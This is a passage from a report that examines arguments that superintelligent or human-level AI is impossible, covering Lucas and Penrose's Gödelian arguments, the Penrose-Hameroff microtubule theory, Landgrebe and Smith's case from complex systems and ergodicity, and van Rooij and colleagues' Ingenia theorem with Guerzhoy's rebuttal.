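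Lucas compares the dispute to a game. His opponent names a machine, and Lucas finds its Gödel sentence. The opponent can add that sentence to the machine as a new axiom, but the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence. The opponent could program the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences forever, but the program would have to follow a finite rule, so the new machine would have a Gödel sentence too. Lucas concludes that a mind can always find a Gödel sentence for whatever machine the opponent names.

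### Whether people can see that the sentence is true

The fourth step is weak. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the system F is consistent, its Gödel sentence G is true. A machine can prove this too, since "if F is consistent, then G" is provable in F. To do more than the machine, a person has to know that F is consistent.

Mathematicians may have good reason to think a system is consistent when it consists of a few familiar axioms. But a program that reproduced all of a person's reasoning might be as complex as the brain. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, sees no reason to think we could tell whether such a system was consistent. If our own reasoning were a sound system of this kind (one that proves only truths), we should expect to be unable to see that it was sound.

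Even experts make mistakes about short lists of axioms. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system of logic from which he hoped to derive arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that it contained a contradiction. Suppose someone who knew Gödel's method had applied Lucas's argument to Frege's system in 1901. They would have concluded that its Gödel sentence was true but unprovable. But the contradiction made every sentence in the system provable, including the Gödel sentence, which was therefore false.

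Lucas admits that we can't formally prove our own consistency, but thinks we can fairly assert it on informal grounds. He says we have to assume it if thought is to be possible at all, and we can resolve to root out any contradictions we find. This is a sensible policy, but a programmer could give a machine the same policy and the same assumption. Lucas would answer that a machine with a new assumption is a different machine, whereas a conscious mind can reflect on itself without an extra part. But people also change when they learn something, and Lucas allows them to use what they have learned.

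It's also doubtful that people could keep finding new Gödel sentences indefinitely. After adding infinitely many to a system, one can add the Gödel sentence of the resulting system, then infinitely many more, and so on. Keeping track of the stages takes more and more complicated notation for infinite numbers, and no mechanical rule produces all of it. Chalmers suggests that at some point the next step may be too complex for us.

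In a commentary on Penrose's later version of the argument, Daryl McCullough proposed the sentence "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose." If Penrose unassailably believed it, it would be false. So if all his unassailable beliefs are true, the sentence is true, and everyone except Penrose can safely believe it. Penrose (1996) called this a travesty of his argument, which concerns proofs available to mathematicians in general, and he compared such sentences to the paradoxical "This sentence is false". He is right that McCullough's sentence isn't arithmetic. But the example suggests that even a thinker that isn't a computer can have a blind spot that others see.

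### Human mistakes

Human mathematicians also make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and no one exposed the error for eleven years. According to Lucas, Hilary Putnam suggested in conversation that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to an inconsistent system. Lucas replied that such a system would affirm anything, while people are selective and withdraw a claim when they find it leads to a contradiction. He thought a fallible machine that corrected itself would still be subject to Gödel's results.

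That isn't true of every such machine. A program could run all other programs side by side, labelling each one "never halts" at first and changing the label if that program halts. Every label would eventually be correct. Turing showed that no program can get every case right if its answers are final. The program would also end up with correct answers about Gödel sentences, because each is equivalent to a claim that some program, such as one that searches for a contradiction, never halts.

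This is a very stupid program, and nobody should trust it, because one can't tell which of its current declarations it will later retract. But it shows that Gödel's theorem limits only machines that never retract anything. Turing said much the same in a 1947 lecture, that the theorems imply nothing about a machine that makes no claim to be infallible.

Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their errors and that his argument concerns what they could prove in principle. He asks how computers could strive for an ideal that lies beyond computation. But the program that declares and withdraws gets closer and closer to such an ideal without using any insight.

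Chalmers prefers not to answer the argument by appealing to human error. If error were the only flaw in the argument, he says, no sound system could duplicate some of our abilities in arithmetic, and we could grasp Gödel sentences only because our reasoning was unsound. He finds that implausible, so he grants that people have an underlying competence free of error and looks for the flaw elsewhere.

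### Turing's reply and Gödel's disjunction

Turing had answered the mathematical objection in his 1950 paper, and Lucas quotes the reply. Turing argued that every machine gets some question wrong, but people often do too, and that catching a machine out is a "petty triumph" over that one machine, since "there would be no question of triumphing simultaneously over *all* machines."

Lucas thought this missed the point. He was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior, and even one trivial difference is enough to show that they aren't. He readily accepted that a machine might do much better than a human mind in nearly all respects.

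The question of whether superintelligence is possible is about superiority, and a machine that far outperformed us at virtually everything would be a superintelligence even if it could not affirm its own Gödel sentence. In practice, no person could affirm that sentence either. Suppose the machine's program takes 10¹⁵ characters to write down, about one for each connection in a human brain, and can't be shortened. The Gödel sentence has to include a description of the program, so a person reading 25 characters a second would need more than a million years to read it.

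In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, Dean and Naibo (2024) draw almost the opposite lesson to Lucas's from theorems of this kind. No algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether it is provable from the usual axioms of mathematics. They argue that finding proofs will therefore stay hard for computers for essentially the same reason it is hard for people. This difficulty gives people no advantage, and it doesn't limit how much better one prover can be than another.

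In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas's. He argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no human could ever solve them by any proof. An example of a problem about whole-number equations is whether x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 has a solution if negative numbers are allowed, which was unknown until someone found one in 2019. Philosophers call Gödel's conclusion his Disjunctive Thesis, and Cheng (2019) discusses it in *Gödel’s incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*.

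Gödel was inclined to believe that the mind surpasses machines, but he didn't claim to have proved it. According to Penrose, Gödel seemed unable to rule out a "theorem-proving machine" that exactly matches human mathematical understanding. People might even discover such a machine empirically. It would be sound, but no human could be certain that it was.

Penrose concedes that such a machine is logically possible but thinks it very far-fetched. It would have to settle questions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and natural selection can't have favoured our ancestors for doing that. He thinks selection favoured a general ability to understand, which mathematicians later put to a new use. Someone who believes the brain is a computer can say the same about a general ability to reason. Evolution therefore doesn't settle the question in dispute, which is whether that ability is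 computable.

### Penrose's argument of 1994

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to repair Lucas's argument. He began with a modest conclusion, that mathematicians don't find truths by an algorithm they could know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this. To threaten AI, Penrose also has to rule out an algorithm that is sound but that we can't know to be sound.

Penrose argued that we could check such an algorithm by examining its axioms and rules one at a time. Chalmers objects that a simulated brain has no list of axioms to examine. It takes in a statement, runs a computation, and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program.

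Penrose replies that the makers of an intelligent robot would at least know the procedures by which it learned, even if the result was too complicated to follow. Present AI largely fits this description, since engineers can state exactly how they train a neural network but often can't say how the trained network reaches its answers. But knowing how a network learned isn't enough to know whether everything it would claim to have proved is true.

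Penrose also had a new argument, which Chalmers thinks most readers missed. In the form that Penrose defended in 1996, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of proof available to humans. For short, "I am F".
2. Our methods of proof are sound. So if I am F, then F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F".
3. So if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and it isn't provable in F′.
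4. But I have just worked out the truth of that sentence from the assumption that I am F, and whatever I can work out from that assumption should be provable in F′.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

This argument is better than Lucas's because it doesn't require anyone to inspect F and find it consistent. Chalmers could find no obvious flaw in it, but eventually blamed the assumption that we know beyond doubt that our own reasoning is sound. Building on a suggestion of McCullough's, he showed that this assumption leads to a contradiction even without any premise about computers.

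Take the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". If I believed it, I would also believe that I believed it, and my beliefs would contradict each other. But I am certain that my beliefs are consistent, so I conclude that I don't believe it. That is what the sentence says, so now I believe it, and I have contradicted myself.

Penrose replied that his argument needs only claims that a particular computation never halts, and that the sentence in this derivation isn't one of them. He imagined a believer who judges only claims of that kind and is always right. No computer could do this, but the believer could be certain of its own reliability without contradiction.

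That seems correct, but it doesn't save the argument. It shows that a being that isn't a computer could be certain of its own soundness, but for a computer, "I will never affirm this sentence" is a claim that a computation never halts, so the contradiction returns. Either mathematicians aren't computers, or they can't be certain that everything they would ever accept as proved is true. Given what happened to Frege and Kempe, it's easier to give up the certainty. Mathematicians can still be extremely confident in most of what they prove, and their methods may be sound.

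### Penrose's proposal about the brain

Penrose is not a dualist. He writes that when he first learned the details of Gödel's theorem, as a graduate student at Cambridge, he was a thoroughly rationalistic and atheistic "anti-mystic". He decided that thought goes beyond computation and kept his belief in science, so he concluded that some physical process in the brain must be non-computable.

His candidate comes from quantum mechanics. A particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being in two places, but an observer always finds it in one of them. Physicists disagree about how this happens, and Penrose thinks gravity is involved. Two arrangements of matter give space-time slightly different shapes, and he proposes that a superposition of the two shapes is unstable and soon becomes one of them.

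Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Superpositions would extend through the microtubules of thousands of nerve cells, and each time a superposition collapsed into a single state, the connections between those cells would change in strength. A law that no computer can simulate would determine which state resulted, though Penrose admits that nobody has found this law.

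Penrose acknowledged in 1996 that the evidence was thin. One theoretical model predicted that water inside microtubules could behave a little like a laser, but he said this might not be the kind of quantum effect he needed. Other calculations suggested that microtubules could process information if their proteins formed one of two known patterns, but some evidence indicated that many microtubules, perhaps most, have the other.

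Critics thought the brain was a very unpromising place for such delicate states. Stanley Klein pointed out that they would be hard to maintain inside microtubules, let alone spread across the gaps between nerve cells. Penrose agreed that this would be extraordinarily difficult, but maintained that brains somehow do it. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in microtubules would break down within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while a nerve cell takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and others disputed his assumptions and calculated a much longer time.

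Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland objected that colchicine, a gout drug, breaks up microtubules without making patients unconscious. Penrose answered that little of the drug reaches a patient's brain, and that most microtubules in nerve cells resist it. If he is right, the objection fails, but that isn't evidence for his theory. In a joint reply, Penrose and Hameroff called their critics' arguments highly misleading and in some respects factually wrong.

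Even clear evidence of quantum effects in nerve cells would not show that the brain does anything non-computable. Ordinary quantum effects are computable, so these effects would also have to follow Penrose's undiscovered law. He calls his reasons for expecting such a law to be non-computable "far from conclusive". He also mentions a very similar theory by other physicists in which the outcome is random, so a computer with a source of random numbers could simulate it.

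### Quantum computers and artificial systems that are not computers

Some enthusiasts hope that quantum computers will achieve hypercomputation, which means computing things no Turing machine can. Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, argue that current evidence does not support this hope. A finite region of space can store only a finite amount of information, and only part of the information needed to describe a quantum state can be extracted. Measuring 300 quantum bits, for instance, yields only 300 ordinary bits. Quantum computers may still be exponentially faster at certain problems.

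Grabowska and Gunia also find nothing to suggest that general intelligence depends on quantum effects. If it doesn't, the lack of hypercomputation is no obstacle to superintelligence on an ordinary computer. Their argument is less effective against Penrose, since he agrees that existing quantum theory is computable and calls for a new one. But it means that if Penrose is right, a standard quantum computer would fall short of the brain in the same way as a laptop.

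As Chalmers replied to Penrose, an artificial system doesn't have to be a computer, and engineers might build into it the same non-computable process that Penrose attributes to the brain. Penrose thinks that natural selection made use of this process without understanding it, so it can't depend on anything supernatural. Engineers who understood it could perhaps put far more of the relevant material into a device than fits inside a skull, and connect the device to an ordinary computer for arithmetic and memory.

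Lucas makes a similar concession. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if his argument is correct, it is impossible in principle to build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans. But Lucas allowed that someone might build a system of valves and relays so complicated that it had a mind of its own and could answer Gödel's question correctly. He would only refuse to call it a machine, because nobody could predict its behavior from its parts, but the name doesn't affect whether superintelligence is possible.

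### What would be left if Penrose were right

If Penrose is right about both the logic and the physics, the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle is false, no Turing machine could perfectly emulate a human brain, and no computer could prove exactly the truths that ideal human mathematicians could prove in principle. That would refute the argument from physics as a case for intelligent computers, but it wouldn't show that the laws of nature forbid superintelligence, since the artificial system needn't be a computer.

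The argument from Gödel wouldn't even show that a computer can't be superintelligent. The philosopher Tim Maudlin pointed out that everything a person ever says or writes is finite, so some program could produce all of it. Penrose told him to "be reasonable". A program that stored an answer to every possible series of questions would need exponentially more memory than a person has, and whoever wrote it would need to understand the questions to supply the right answers.

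Those are good objections to storing answers in advance, as Block's imaginary machine does. But Maudlin is right that Gödel's theorem on its own doesn't limit what a computer can do in a finite time. To conclude that computers can't outperform us, Penrose must also claim that non-computable understanding makes a difference in a wide range of ordinary tasks.

Penrose does make this claim, and it is much easier to test than his physics. He expected that sensitive enough questioning would eventually expose most computers that lacked understanding. He cited a set of chess problems that had separated people from computers almost completely. Some were designed to be easy for people and hard for computers, and others the reverse. He also wrote that he didn't believe a computer-controlled robot could converse as easily and intelligently as the imaginary one in his book. Language models now hold conversations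 like that every day. Computers have also settled open questions in mathematics, including a problem about Boolean algebras that Dean and Naibo discuss, and more recent AI systems have gone much further. If understanding is non-computable, computers can do much more without it than Penrose expected.

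## The argument that intelligence cannot be modelled or learned

Penrose thinks the brain does something no computer can do. Other critics of AGI make arguments that depend on neither an undiscovered law of physics nor a soul. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith are materialists who think a person is too complex to model adequately. A group led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij grants that thinking is a form of computation, but argues that training a machine to behave like people would take an astronomical amount of time.

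Both arguments are mainly about what people can build, so they don't show that the laws of nature forbid superintelligence. But they are presented as mathematical results, not as ordinary doubts about engineering. If they are correct, no amount of ingenuity or money will produce a human-level machine by the methods they cover.

### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which first appeared in 2022 and had a second edition in 2025. It goes roughly as follows:

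1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely a human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers can only execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

In what Landgrebe and Smith call a complex system, the parts depend on one another, a constant flow of energy keeps the system from settling down, the same event has different effects in different contexts, and new kinds of behaviour can appear that no fixed list of variables covers. A mechanical clock with hundreds of parts is complicated but not complex in this sense, because a few equations capture what it does. Conversation is complex. Someone who says "fine" may be agreeing, giving up or starting a quarrel, and the reply can change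 which of these it turns out to be. Landgrebe and Smith argued in an earlier paper that AI models can't emulate the contexts that dialogues create or the shifting intentions of the speakers.

They also think that a partial model of a person isn't enough, because intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to work. Their evidence is that brain diseases and psychoactive drugs do a lot of damage even though they disturb only part of the brain's functioning. This shows that brains are sensitive to some changes, but not that every intelligent system must contain everything a brain contains, just as sand ruining a petrol engine doesn't show that every car needs a petrol engine.

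### Ergodicity

The argument's central mathematical idea is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if its average over time along one history equals its average over all its possible histories. For example, the average roll of a fair die will be close to 3.5 whether one person rolls it 6,000 times or 6,000 people each roll one once. So you can learn about the whole crowd by watching one die for long enough.

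The exact definition starts with a set of possible states, a probability for each collection of states, and a rule T that takes the system from one state to the next without changing those probabilities. The system is ergodic if every collection of states that it can neither enter nor leave has a probability of 0 or 1. In other words, the possible states don't divide into separate regions, each with some chance of containing the system forever. In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved what follows for any measurable quantity f with a finite average. For almost every starting state x,

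[f(x) + f(Tx) + f(T²x) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)] / n → E[f] as n grows.

The left side is the average of f over the first n steps of one history, and E[f] is the average of f over all possible states.

Landgrebe and Smith give the example of an idealised bottle of water at rest. Every molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so you can learn how the molecules are distributed by following one of them for long enough. This is no longer true if someone heats or shakes the bottle.

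They take a more surprising example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin decides whether your wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. If you start with £100, there are four equally likely histories of the first two rounds:

| First round | Second round | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Win | Win | £225 |
| Win | Lose | £90 |
| Lose | Win | £90 |
| Lose | Lose | £36 |

Three of the four players have lost money, even though the average of £110.25 makes the gamble look attractive. The average across all possible histories grows by a factor of (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05 each round. But someone who plays for a long time wins about half the rounds, and a win and a loss together multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round. After 100 rounds the average is about £13,000 because a few players have won enormous amounts, while the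 typical player has 52 pence.

So treating a non-ergodic process as ergodic can be a serious mistake. But the gamble is an awkward example for Landgrebe and Smith, because it is non-ergodic and a few lines of arithmetic can model it completely. They say the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurrent patterns. That may be true, but then the lack of patterns is what makes those systems hard to model, and calling them non-ergodic doesn't show that they lack patterns.

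A non-ergodic process can be easy to learn. Suppose a bag contains two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. You draw a coin at random and toss it forever. The average over all possible histories is 50% heads, but in any one history it is 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet a simple program given the first hundred tosses could predict the later ones with about 90% accuracy.

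### Training data and deployment

Landgrebe and Smith connect ergodicity to machine learning through the gap between the data that engineers use to train a system and the situations the system meets later. In supervised learning, an engineer has n examples, each consisting of an input x and a correct output y, and looks for a function f that makes the average error on them small:

R̂(f) = [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)] / n.

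The loss measures how bad each mistake is. The engineer wants a small expected error on new cases. By the usual theorems, a small average error on enough examples makes this likely, provided the search for f wasn't too flexible and the new cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples.

If the new cases come from a different distribution, the theorems don't apply. A program that learned to forecast restaurant bookings from ten years of records would have failed badly in March 2020. Landgrebe and Smith think that people and their surroundings are always producing situations that earlier data don't represent, so nobody can collect an adequate sample.

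They are right that such a system has no guarantee of working, but it can still work. When the pandemic hit in March 2020, restaurant owners had only past experience to draw on and no guarantee that it would help, yet many of them switched to takeaway meals within days. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that nobody can prove the future will resemble the past, and people manage without that proof.

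Landgrebe and Smith's definition of intelligence makes this problem worse for them. They say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. If so, a physical system with finite past experience can cope with a non-ergodic world. They would say that brains have some means of doing this that computers lack. That could be true, but the argument about training data doesn't identify this means, because brains face the same gap between past and future.

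Landgrebe and Smith also hold that all of inanimate nature is complex and non-ergodic. If these properties stopped machines from coping with a system, ordinary control devices wouldn't work. But a thermostat keeps a room warm without a model of the weather, and an autopilot keeps an airliner level in turbulent air that nobody can predict in detail. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that these devices deal with only a few kinds of disturbance, whereas a person has to deal with anything. Their argument would then depend on the open-ended range of situations a person faces, and they would need a separate reason to think that no machine could handle it.

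Landgrebe and Smith predict that good enough tests will show that machines can't cope with sequences of tokens (the fragments of words that language models process) absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is false. Most long sentences that people type have never appeared before, and language models answer them sensibly every day. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean sequences that are new in some deeper way. But a machine's proof of an open mathematical problem was not in its training data, and it's hard to see why that wouldn't count as deeply new. They distrust much of the evidence from tests, partly because test questions leak into training data, but an unsolved problem has no published answer to leak.

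Landgrebe and Smith also mention practical intelligence, the largely unconscious skill with which people move and handle things. They think machines can't acquire it because no relevant training data could ever exist. But a robot with cameras and touch sensors could collect data by trying things and falling over, much as a child does. It wouldn't have to rely on written descriptions of skills such as riding a bicycle, which are a poor substitute for practice.

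### Universal approximation

Defenders of AGI sometimes answer Landgrebe and Smith with a theorem about neural networks. The simplest kind of network computes weighted sums of its inputs, passes each sum through a fixed curve, and takes a weighted sum of the results, with all the weights adjustable. In 1989 George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved that such networks are universal approximators. This means that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error greater than zero, some network stays within that margin of the function over the whole range. So if intelligent behaviour is a function from what you perceive to what you do, a large enough network can represent it.

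Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorem but think it gives their opponents little support, because it proves that a suitable network exists, not that any amount of training will find it. Similarly, some arrangement of letters is a better novel than *Middlemarch*, but knowing this doesn't help anyone write it. This is a good reply, and it shows that the theorem alone can't settle whether intelligence can be learned.

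Their other reply is that the theorem applies only to a fixed function with a fixed range of inputs, while the right thing to do changes with the world. This is less convincing, because if the right answer to "fine" depends on the conversation so far, the function can take the whole conversation as its input. Legg and Hutter's agents work this way. The function can stay fixed while the behaviour it produces changes with experience. A human life also contains only a finite amount of experience, so the range of inputs needn't be unlimited.

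### Their replies to the argument from physics

Landgrebe and Smith give three replies to the argument that a universal computer could simulate a brain. The replies concern the simulation principle, the data a simulation would need, and how useful a simulation would be.

Landgrebe and Smith note that the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle is only a conjecture, as Deutsch accepts. They add that modern physics gives only very incomplete models of nature, most of which suit artificial or highly idealised settings. This leaves open whether the complete laws are computable, but they don't claim that the laws aren't. They say explicitly that the dynamics of a complex system could be computable once known.

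They deny that anyone could come to know them. To simulate a brain exactly, you would need its Hamiltonian (the mathematical expression that determines how a quantum system changes) and the initial quantum state of its roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. You would also need to describe the surroundings with which the brain keeps exchanging energy and information. Nobody has such a description or any way to make the measurements it would require.

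This is a strong objection to simulating a brain particle by particle, but an emulation can be much cruder, and there is good reason to think that most of the detail doesn't matter. Heat jostles the molecules in your brain at random, so their exact arrangement changes from moment to moment, yet you can still do long division. Human competence must therefore depend on features that survive the jostling. Nobody knows exactly which features these are, and finding out may take a very long time, but there are far fewer of them than possible states of 10²⁶ particles.

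Finally, Landgrebe and Smith argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one history of a non-ergodic system, and wouldn't be a model that predicts an open environment. That's true, but the original brain doesn't contain such a model either. An exact simulation of Einstein made in 1904 might not have predicted what he would do in 1905, since the two would soon have had different experiences, but it would still have been as good at physics as he was. Landgrebe and Smith therefore grant what a defender of human-level AI wants.

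Landgrebe and Smith call AGI mathematically impossible and say that no machine will ever achieve it. But they also say that simulation could be possible in principle even if, as they believe, the relevant models can't be obtained in practice. In this report's terms, they deny that AGI is practically possible but leave open whether it is physically possible.

### Building things without a model

Even as a claim about what is possible in practice, the argument depends on the premise that nobody can build an intelligent system without an adequate model of intelligence. People have often made things they couldn't model. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was, and breeders produced sheepdogs without knowing any genetics. Evolution also produced human brains without any model of intelligence.

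Being unable to fully explain the mind in terms of the brain would not necessarily prevent people from making one. Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023) argue in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism* that complexity can make such explanations unachievable in principle, even if everything is physical.

Landgrebe and Smith apply their claim to machine learning as well as traditional programming. They count a trained neural network as an implicit model, found by an optimisation algorithm rather than a person. They don't think people can model complex systems as a whole, either with explicit equations or with the help of such algorithms.

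But evolution is also an optimisation process. It had only past generations to work with, the environment kept changing, and nothing guaranteed that genes which had worked before would work again. If these conditions made it impossible to find an intelligent system, we wouldn't exist. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that evolution worked with living matter, which doesn't have to be described in equations before it can do anything. That difference is important, but it is an objection to computers, not to artificial systems in general. And since they allow that the brain's dynamics could be computable, they can't rule out that a suitable program exists, only argue that people won't find it, on the grounds that nothing guarantees that what worked before will work again.

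### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that even if a suitable program exists, finding it by learning from human behaviour would be intractable. They accept that human cognition is a form of computation, and they think this idea is valuable for psychology. They dispute the inference that engineers can therefore build a human-like mind, and especially that engineers inevitably will before long. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread".

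They imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who wants to use machine learning to create a human-like AI. Her data contain no errors or bias, she can draw as many samples as she has time for, and she can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. Each sample pairs a situation with something a human might do in it. The paper calls her task AI-by-Learning and defines it as follows.

She is given a way to sample from a distribution D of situations and behaviours, and a limit K on the length of her program. With probability at least δ(n), she has to find a program A, no longer than K, such that

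Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

The symbols mean the following:

- s is a situation, written as a string of n zeros and ones, which D selects at random.
- A(s) is what the program does in that situation.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and |B| is how many there are.
- Bₛ is the set of behaviours that a human might display in situation s.
- |Bₛ| / |B| is therefore the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like.
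- δ(n) and ε(n) may be small but not negligible, which means that for some fixed power d they are at least 1/nᵈ once n is large enough.

This is a very low standard. Suppose there are eight possible behaviours and a human might display two of them, so a random guess succeeds 25% of the time. If n is 100, ε is 1/n² and δ is 1/n, Dr. Ingenia's program only has to succeed 25.01% of the time, and her method only has to produce such a program once in a hundred attempts.

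### The Ingenia theorem

van Rooij and colleagues call their result the Ingenia theorem. It says that AI-by-Learning is intractable, so that no method can solve it in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The difference is enormous. If n is 100, then n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. A computer that performed a billion steps a second would finish 10,000 steps almost at once, but it would need about 40 trillion years for 2¹⁰⁰.

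The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. You can sample pairs (x, y) from some distribution, where x is a string of n zeros and ones and y is a single 0 or 1. You also have a number k and a promise that one of these statements is true:

- *Perfect*: some efficient program of length at most k always predicts y correctly from x.
- *Chance*: no program of length at most k, however slow, predicts y correctly with a probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

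If n is 10,000 and c is 1/2, the extra term in the second statement is only 1/2¹⁰⁰. So either a perfect program exists or no program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and you have to say which is true.

The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. Encryption gives some intuition for why. A message in a good cipher looks like random noise, although a short program containing the key would decode it. You could try every program of length k, but there are about 2ᵏ of them.

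Van Rooij and colleagues argue that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Suppose that someone has such a method.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, and give the samples to the method.
3. Test the program it produces on new samples, and count how often the program is right.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
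5. If the best program does noticeably better than chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

In a perfect case a good program exists, so the method should find one that beats chance by a noticeable margin in at least some of the attempts. In a chance case no such program exists. The procedure would therefore quickly give the right answer with high probability, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so the method can't exist.

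Like nearly all results of this kind, the theorem depends on an unproved assumption. Hirahara showed the problem is NP-hard, which means a fast solution to it would yield fast solutions to every problem whose answers are easy to check. The assumption is that some of those problems have no fast solution. Most computer scientists believe this, so relying on it is a minor weakness.

Van Rooij and colleagues say that any system engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that fails to capture human behaviour even approximately. If a system seems human-like, they think its makers haven't tested it critically enough. They also reject the idea of building a mind from parts, such as one system for language and another for reasoning. If engineers could make and combine the parts quickly, they could make the whole quickly, which the theorem rules out.

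### Guerzhoy's reply

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the theorem isn't about human behaviour. He points out that the paper that presents it uses the letter D for two things. When the paper introduces Dr. Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of what humans do in various situations. In the proof, D can be any distribution from which a program can draw samples in polynomial time.

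The proof needs the broader meaning. Using Dr. Ingenia's method to solve Perfect-vs-Chance requires giving it data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do with people. A method that works on human data might fail on that data, and then the procedure would give wrong answers and there would be no contradiction. The paper's appendix avoids this by requiring that the method work "regardless of the distribution". But a method like that could learn almost anything, and Dr. Ingenia only needs one that can learn human behaviour.

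The proof shows that no method can quickly learn every pattern that a fast program could produce. Computer scientists have known this, at least in outline, since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. The proof doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the patterns that can't be learned.

To show the mistake, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Nothing in the proof refers to people, so it would equally show that no method can learn to classify the photographs. But a neural network learned to do this well in 2012. One could insist that the network succeeded at an intractable task, so Guerzhoy adds the simpler example of learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The same proof would show that this obviously tractable task is intractable.

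Learning to compare a picture's average brightness with a threshold stays easy however many pixels the picture has. This answers an objection van Rooij and colleagues might raise, that the photographs are a narrow task of fixed size while their theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex.

Guerzhoy also compares the mistake to assuming that a particular logic puzzle is hard because the general problem is. Suppose you have to choose guests for a party, subject to a long list of conditions such as "invite Ann or Bob, or leave out Carla". No known method solves every puzzle of this kind quickly, but a fast method exists for those in which each condition mentions at most two people, however long the list.

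Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language. The theorem's standard is so low that this structure seems to make the formal task trivial. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything would be human-like far more often than chance, because a person might give that answer to most questions, while nearly all random strings of zeros and ones are gibberish. Such a program is easy to write and nowhere near human intelligence. If it meets the standard, the theorem can't be right about human data, and the paper's claim that existing AI systems fail to meet the same standard is hard to believe.

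Other theorems about what AI can't do have the same kind of problem as the Ingenia theorem. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys such theorems and finds that some are too specific to be of much use, or depend on unstated assumptions that limit where they apply.

### Whether the proof can be repaired

One possible defence is that the proof doesn't allow arbitrary distributions, only those that a program can sample in polynomial time. According to Guerzhoy, the paper and van Rooij imply that this restriction is significant. But it excludes too little, because a program can also quickly produce endless strings of nonsense that no human would utter.

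Repairing the argument would require describing the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and then showing that it is hard to learn. Nobody has such a description. Even "human-like" has no exact definition, since people differ and the same person may act differently in the same situation.

Someone might try to avoid this by finding one part of human behaviour that can't be learned. People can follow algorithms with pen and paper, and some algorithms produce results that look random. Suppose a spy encrypts messages by combining each letter with a letter from a secret random list, and never uses the list again. Without seeing the list, neither a machine nor a human could learn to predict the encrypted messages, so this doesn't reveal an ability that machines lack. If the data included the list and the spy's working, the task would be easy. Guerzhoy concludes that anyone trying to repair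 the argument this way would have to find a part of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and interesting.

A repair would probably also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. The networks that did well on ImageNet apply the same small detectors to every part of a picture, so what they learn about a cat in one corner also helps them recognise a cat in the middle. This bias suits photographs, though it would be useless for breaking ciphers. Some method may have biases that suit human behaviour equally well. Children evidently have such biases, since they learn to talk and behave like the people around them from far less than an astronomical number of examples.

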